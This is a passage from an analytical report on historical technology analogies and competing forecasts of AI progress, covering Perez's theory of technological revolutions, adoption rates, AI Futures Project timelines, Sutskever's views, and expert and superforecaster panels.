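In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez also examined the role of finance. She counted five revolutions since the 1770s: mechanised industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and the car, and information technology. She argued that each begins with an installation period, when speculative investors fund new infrastructure far beyond current demand, and that this period ends in a crash. In the deployment period that follows, use of the technology changes as governments set new rules, ordinary businesses adopt it and the gains spread.

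Perez's theory makes different predictions for AI depending on whether AI is a sixth technological revolution or a late part of the information revolution. If it is a sixth revolution, the data centres of 2026 belong to the installation phase, and a crash should come before most of the benefits. If it is part of the information revolution, which Perez dates from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, the crash came in 2000 and AI belongs to the deployment phase. The theory is testable only if an analyst picks one reading in advance, because choosing afterwards would make it fit almost any outcome. On the first reading, the theory would be refuted if AI spread through the economy for ten years without a financial crash, or if a crash came and use of AI did not recover.

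The share of national output invested in a boom gives some idea of how much is at risk. British railway companies invested about 7% of national output in 1847, the peak of the railway mania. American telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1% in 2000. The four large cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 2.3% of US output, up from 1.3% in 2025. This planned spending is above the telecoms peak and about a third of the railway peak, but the comparison is rough, partly because some of the spending is not for AI.

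A more important difference is how long the assets last. Britain's railway network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850. Many shareholders lost heavily, but the track carried passengers for generations. Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed in 2000, and internet firms later used it cheaply. If AI chips last about five years, their owners must find customers soon, because anyone who bought the chips after a long slump would get obsolete equipment. Buildings, power plants and grid connections would keep their value better. So an AI crash would leave less behind for a deployment period than the railway and telecoms crashes did.

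Investment booms don't always produce jumps in the technology's performance. AI Impacts looked at total cable capacity across the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018, a period that includes the telecoms boom and crash. It found no jump equal to 10 or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and Grace describes the series as "pretty smooth". A fall in AI share prices would therefore be poor evidence that technical progress had stopped.

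### Speed of adoption

Individuals have taken up generative AI faster than they took up earlier digital technologies. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product or service. About 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. In their August 2025 survey, not quite three years after ChatGPT appeared, about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI. The Stanford figure for May 2026 is 62%.

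Generative AI's lead over computers in adoption is smaller at work. About a quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, while 41% used generative AI in November 2025.

The comparison also favours AI because it was easier to start using. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, and an internet user in 1995 needed a computer and a modem. ChatGPT was a free website that people could open on phones they already owned, so its quick spread was partly a continuation of the spread of phones and the internet. The comparison also depends on the starting date, since Apple and others sold personal computers from 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower.

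Adoption figures are therefore good evidence that access to AI is no longer an obstacle, but little evidence that organisations will reorganise around it faster than they did around the computer. In David's account of electrification, the main productivity gains came only after factories had reorganised.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Some trends end, as the rise in flight speed did. The speed record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, and then by 129 a year as jets set new records. It reached about 2,190 miles an hour in 1976 and has not changed since. Airliner speeds stopped rising even earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at close to 600 miles an hour, slightly faster than most airliners today.

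Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners. Sonic booms led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic flights over land, which ruled out most of the possible routes. Each further increase in speed also saved less time. A 3,500-mile flight takes just over six hours at 560 miles an hour. Flying at 1,350 miles an hour saves more than three and a half hours, but doubling the speed again would save only another hour and twenty minutes, less than many passengers spend at the airport. Airlines instead worked on cheaper tickets and fuel economy, where progress continued.

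The closest parallel in AI to supersonic flight is the rising cost of running the best models. If each further gain at the frontier costs several times more per task, customers may settle for models as capable as last year's best at a tenth of the price. The highest benchmark scores would then flatten while use kept growing. The parallel is imperfect because a fixed level of AI ability has become five times cheaper every year, while supersonic flight had no comparable fall in price.

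Other trends flattened for different reasons. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never had enough passengers or cargo, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Progress on matrix multiplication slowed because mathematicians ran short of ideas. *How much has discovery accelerated?* shows the best known exponent falling from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990 and hardly at all since. In all three cases, the trend itself gave little sign that it was about to end. Analysts who had looked at costs and customers would have had a better chance of predicting the first two.

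### The limits of analogy

Perez's theory rests on five revolutions and David's on one especially well-documented case. People also choose such cases after they know how they ended. The comparisons leave out technologies that attracted a few years of excitement and then disappeared, although there must be many. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to choosing the time window and the measure to fit a narrative. Such choices can matter a great deal, as with the ship *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts calculated that, against an exponential trend, the ship's size was a jump of about 400 years of progress. Earlier naval ships had grown along a steeper curve, and against that curve the jump is only 11 to 13 years.

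The larger problem with these comparisons is that AI may now speed up its own development, and no earlier technology did so to the degree that METR reports at Anthropic. Some did so to a lesser degree. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Computing is the best precedent, and this feedback did not make its progress accelerate indefinitely. Computing costs fell quickly for 70 years, at a varying pace, and then the decline slowed. But a chip-design program only carries out steps that engineers have specified, while an AI agent can propose the next experiment and write the code for it.

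Research on performance curves gives another reason to doubt the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a model that attributes the speed of improvement at least partly to how a technology's components interact. The paper also describes it as an empirical finding that effort in a field has little influence on its rate of progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) likewise cites evidence that performance keeps growing exponentially even where the number of patents does not. If effort matters that little, millions of AI systems doing research would speed up AI much less than their number suggests. But the fields studied relied on human researchers, whose numbers change slowly, so they offer no example of research effort growing tenfold in a year.

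## What forecasters and analysts conclude

AI has no close precedent, so anyone who predicts its next few years has to guess. Forecasts add little new data, and their value depends on the forecasters' methods and the accuracy of their earlier forecasts. Several forecasts based on the same report are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

### Ages of research and scaling

Some analysts divide the past into periods. *The Scaling Era*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025 that draws on his interviews with leading researchers and company heads. In Limitless' podcast interview *Dwarkesh Patel*, he explained the title by saying that developers had used about four times as much compute each year for a decade, and that this growth mattered more than any single invention.

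By that account, compute was already growing just as fast before the era began, which agrees with the compute record, where growth does not accelerate around 2019. The cause of the growth changed, as researchers came to trust one recipe and companies paid to scale it up. The era also continues past the book's final date. Patel expected fourfold growth to last until 2028, or 2030 at most, before energy, advanced chips and national income limited it.

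Dwarkesh Patel's book of interviews is better evidence of what AI's leaders believed than of when anything will happen. Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* points to a footnote in which Patel warns that each interviewee defines artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most intellectual work) differently. Their predicted dates for AGI therefore can't be averaged.

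Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dated the phases differently in an interview of 25 November 2025 (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever said that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current methods would keep improving models without a stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. In the interview, he said that the missing piece was generalisation. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100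 hours. He also suspected that developers design their RL tasks with benchmarks in mind.

The results of 2026 only partly support Sutskever's claim of an age of research. Developers did get more from new training methods than from bigger pretraining runs, but they also increased their spending on compute enormously, much of it for RL. Sutskever said he wouldn't call the growth of RL "scaling", and admitted that the boundary was becoming ambiguous. If the boundary is that loose, almost any year could count as an age of research. Pretraining also improved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining perplexity (a model's uncertainty about the next word) had improved over time, though that improvement could come from scale or from research.

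The evidence on his claim about generalisation is mixed. In TasteVal, models lost about half their efficiency when they didn't know how their work would be scored, which is consistent with his claim. But in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz treats the proof as established and reports that Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A student who had only memorised techniques would be unlikely to produce such a proof, although mathematics is also the field where work is easiest to check.

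Sutskever has a stake in the answer because he runs Safe Superintelligence, and a company with less compute does better if progress depends more on ideas. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), while Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments.

### Forecasts of faster progress

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts close to that scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

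Six authors forecast when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All six think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030.

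METR estimated a twofold speed-up in progress, about 80% of it due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude does | Late 2027 |
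| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures. In the runs that match METR's finding, AI can usually already choose experiments as well as a median researcher, and its contribution keeps growing. The dates moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

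Keeping only the matching runs treats METR's estimate as certain. In August even the most aggressive author's settings had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Suppose that 4% was right, and that an investigation like METR's would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is true then becomes

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

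The 80% and 10% are invented, and the model may deserve the distrust instead, a possibility the authors consider. But a forecaster should usually move part of the way towards a surprising measurement. The authors' final forecasts do allow for other evidence, and they call their search for what the model got wrong highly preliminary.

The project's dates have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025 its model put superintelligence in July 2034 and an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, in May 2031, according to 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Four months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date for the automated coder earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, had thought such an AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut that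 to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had concluded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for such forecasts, partly because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (model) | Automated coder | May 2031 |
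| April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 (all six authors) | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The coder is the easier milestone, so the forecasts have moved more since December than the dates alone suggest. Medians that move this far within a year give outsiders good reason to assume a wide margin of error around the latest one, even though forecasters are right to update on new evidence.

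Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, the speed-up from AI help was only 17% of what they had predicted, while company revenue was at 80%. According to a reply to the newsletter, revenue has since exceeded the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo now place the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, so either it grew extraordinarily fast in 2026 or the two estimates don't measure the same thing.

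Other forecasters also changed their views after METR's report. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or of a government's overthrow, within six months. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively" implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which collected these remarks, notes that even in this community, most people expect such extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. It also describes the community as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. A dozen alarmed forecasts that follow the same report, from people who know each other, are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent judgements.

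Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

AI progress appears to have been slower than some forecasts and faster than others. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, and with weeks to go, AI at Anthropic still works mainly as an assistant. But Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

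### Forecasts that extend the trend

Anthropic made a simpler forecast in *When AI builds itself*. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling about every four months, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, that pace gives about 76 hours in January 2027, or about two working weeks, and about 600 hours a year later. However, METR can no longer reliably measure this length. Anthropic also had a financial interest in forecasting fast progress because it had shares to sell.

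Someone who denies that AI has entered a new phase may still expect it to transform the economy around 2030. In spring 2026, Todd thought that a continuation of existing trends would probably produce something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could produce it in one or two.

Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of whether the trend would hold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said it was near the existing trend. Todd cites an outside ECI estimate of about 161, which is close to trend and supports Marcus's view. But Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months, and Todd used that index to predict an 80% time horizon of about six hours.

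Naam's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four, which is short of Todd's prediction but still about four times the horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Marcus's remark was accurate for one measure but premature as a general conclusion. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reports that he had dismissed *AI 2027* as science-fiction nonsense, so he also had a reputation to defend.

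### Forecasts of slower progress

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that RL and longer answers were cheap to expand only at first. His forecast can easily be checked against Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI, which rises from about 170 in January 2027 to about 184 a year later. A gain of seven points over that year would mean that the rate of progress had halved.

Yann LeCun's objection concerns the limits of language models rather than their rate of progress. In a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy, he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that a capable system must learn from video and other sensory data to predict what its actions will do. Rising scores in mathematics and coding are only weak evidence against this argument. A language model that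 could learn unfamiliar physical work about as quickly as a person would be stronger evidence. LeCun has left Meta to found a company that develops the alternative, so he too has a financial interest in the approach he recommends.

The strongest new evidence for slower progress comes from real work at Google and OpenAI. According to Naam, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The time horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's horizon for real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

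Much of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar estimate, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies two or three times shorter than METR's. Its author also acknowledged underestimating horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, which he found to be about 20 times METR's rather than the roughly four times he had expected.

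A constant gap, however large, only delays a forecast. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of four adds eight months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean that the benchmarks overstate the speed of progress. The claim is based on four months at one company, and the Redwood author saw no rapid widening. OpenAI's November report on its own research gives Naam some support. According to Mother Jones, the report found only a small increase in the models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, even though many employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore not be typical.

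### Panels and surveys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, doesn't choose between these views. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This fairly summarizes the uncertainty in February 2026, but hardly any outcome could prove it wrong.

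Panels of forecasters give dates for future AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports predictions from AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines predictions from anyone who registers. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

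| Forecasters | Date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
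| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. The last two rows describe almost the same thing, since an occupation is a set of tasks, yet the same group of researchers gave answers 69 years apart. Since wording changes their answers that much, they don't have a firm date in mind.

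The institute's experts gave a median of 2050 on the condition that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that condition an 80% chance, so without it the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and their median would be later than 2050.

The panels have mostly underestimated AI. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date for machines doing every task was 2060, and within a year it had moved 13 years earlier. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models reached that standard in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These misses justify moving the panels' dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much, because benchmarks have been easier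 for AI to master than occupations.

All of these panels also answered before METR's report. AI forecasters could update faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions. The AI Futures forecasts are conditional, and nobody will be able to score them if companies slow down in 2027.

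### What separates the forecasters

Much of the disagreement is about which evidence to trust. The AI Futures Project gives most weight to Anthropic's index and METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see. Naam prefers records of everyday tasks, and the panels seem to rely more on how long broad changes usually take. METR accepts no money from AI companies but acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them, according to Mother Jones. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, which short timelines make more urgent.

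Forecasters who agree on the data can still disagree about whether each gain in AI speeds up the next. If the doubled pace that METR reports continues, 2027 will bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. If each gain does speed up the next, the AI Futures Model projects four to five years' worth, according to the data-visualisation group Globaia.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a superhuman AI researcher is three years away at the old pace. It would arrive at the end of 2029 if that pace continued, in mid-2028 if the pace doubled and then held steady, and during 2027 with the feedback the model assumes. Globaia also cites writers at the publication Scheme, who think superintelligence would come around 2030 if one larger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is 1.2- to 1.5-fold.

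The remaining disagreement is about adoption. The AI Futures milestones describe what AI could do, but even a system able to automate all office work would have to get past existing procedures, laws and old software before offices could use it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Both forecasts could be right, with AI progress speeding up in 2027 and widespread use following long afterwards, unless a superhuman AI researcher also made it much easier to reorganise institutions such as banks.
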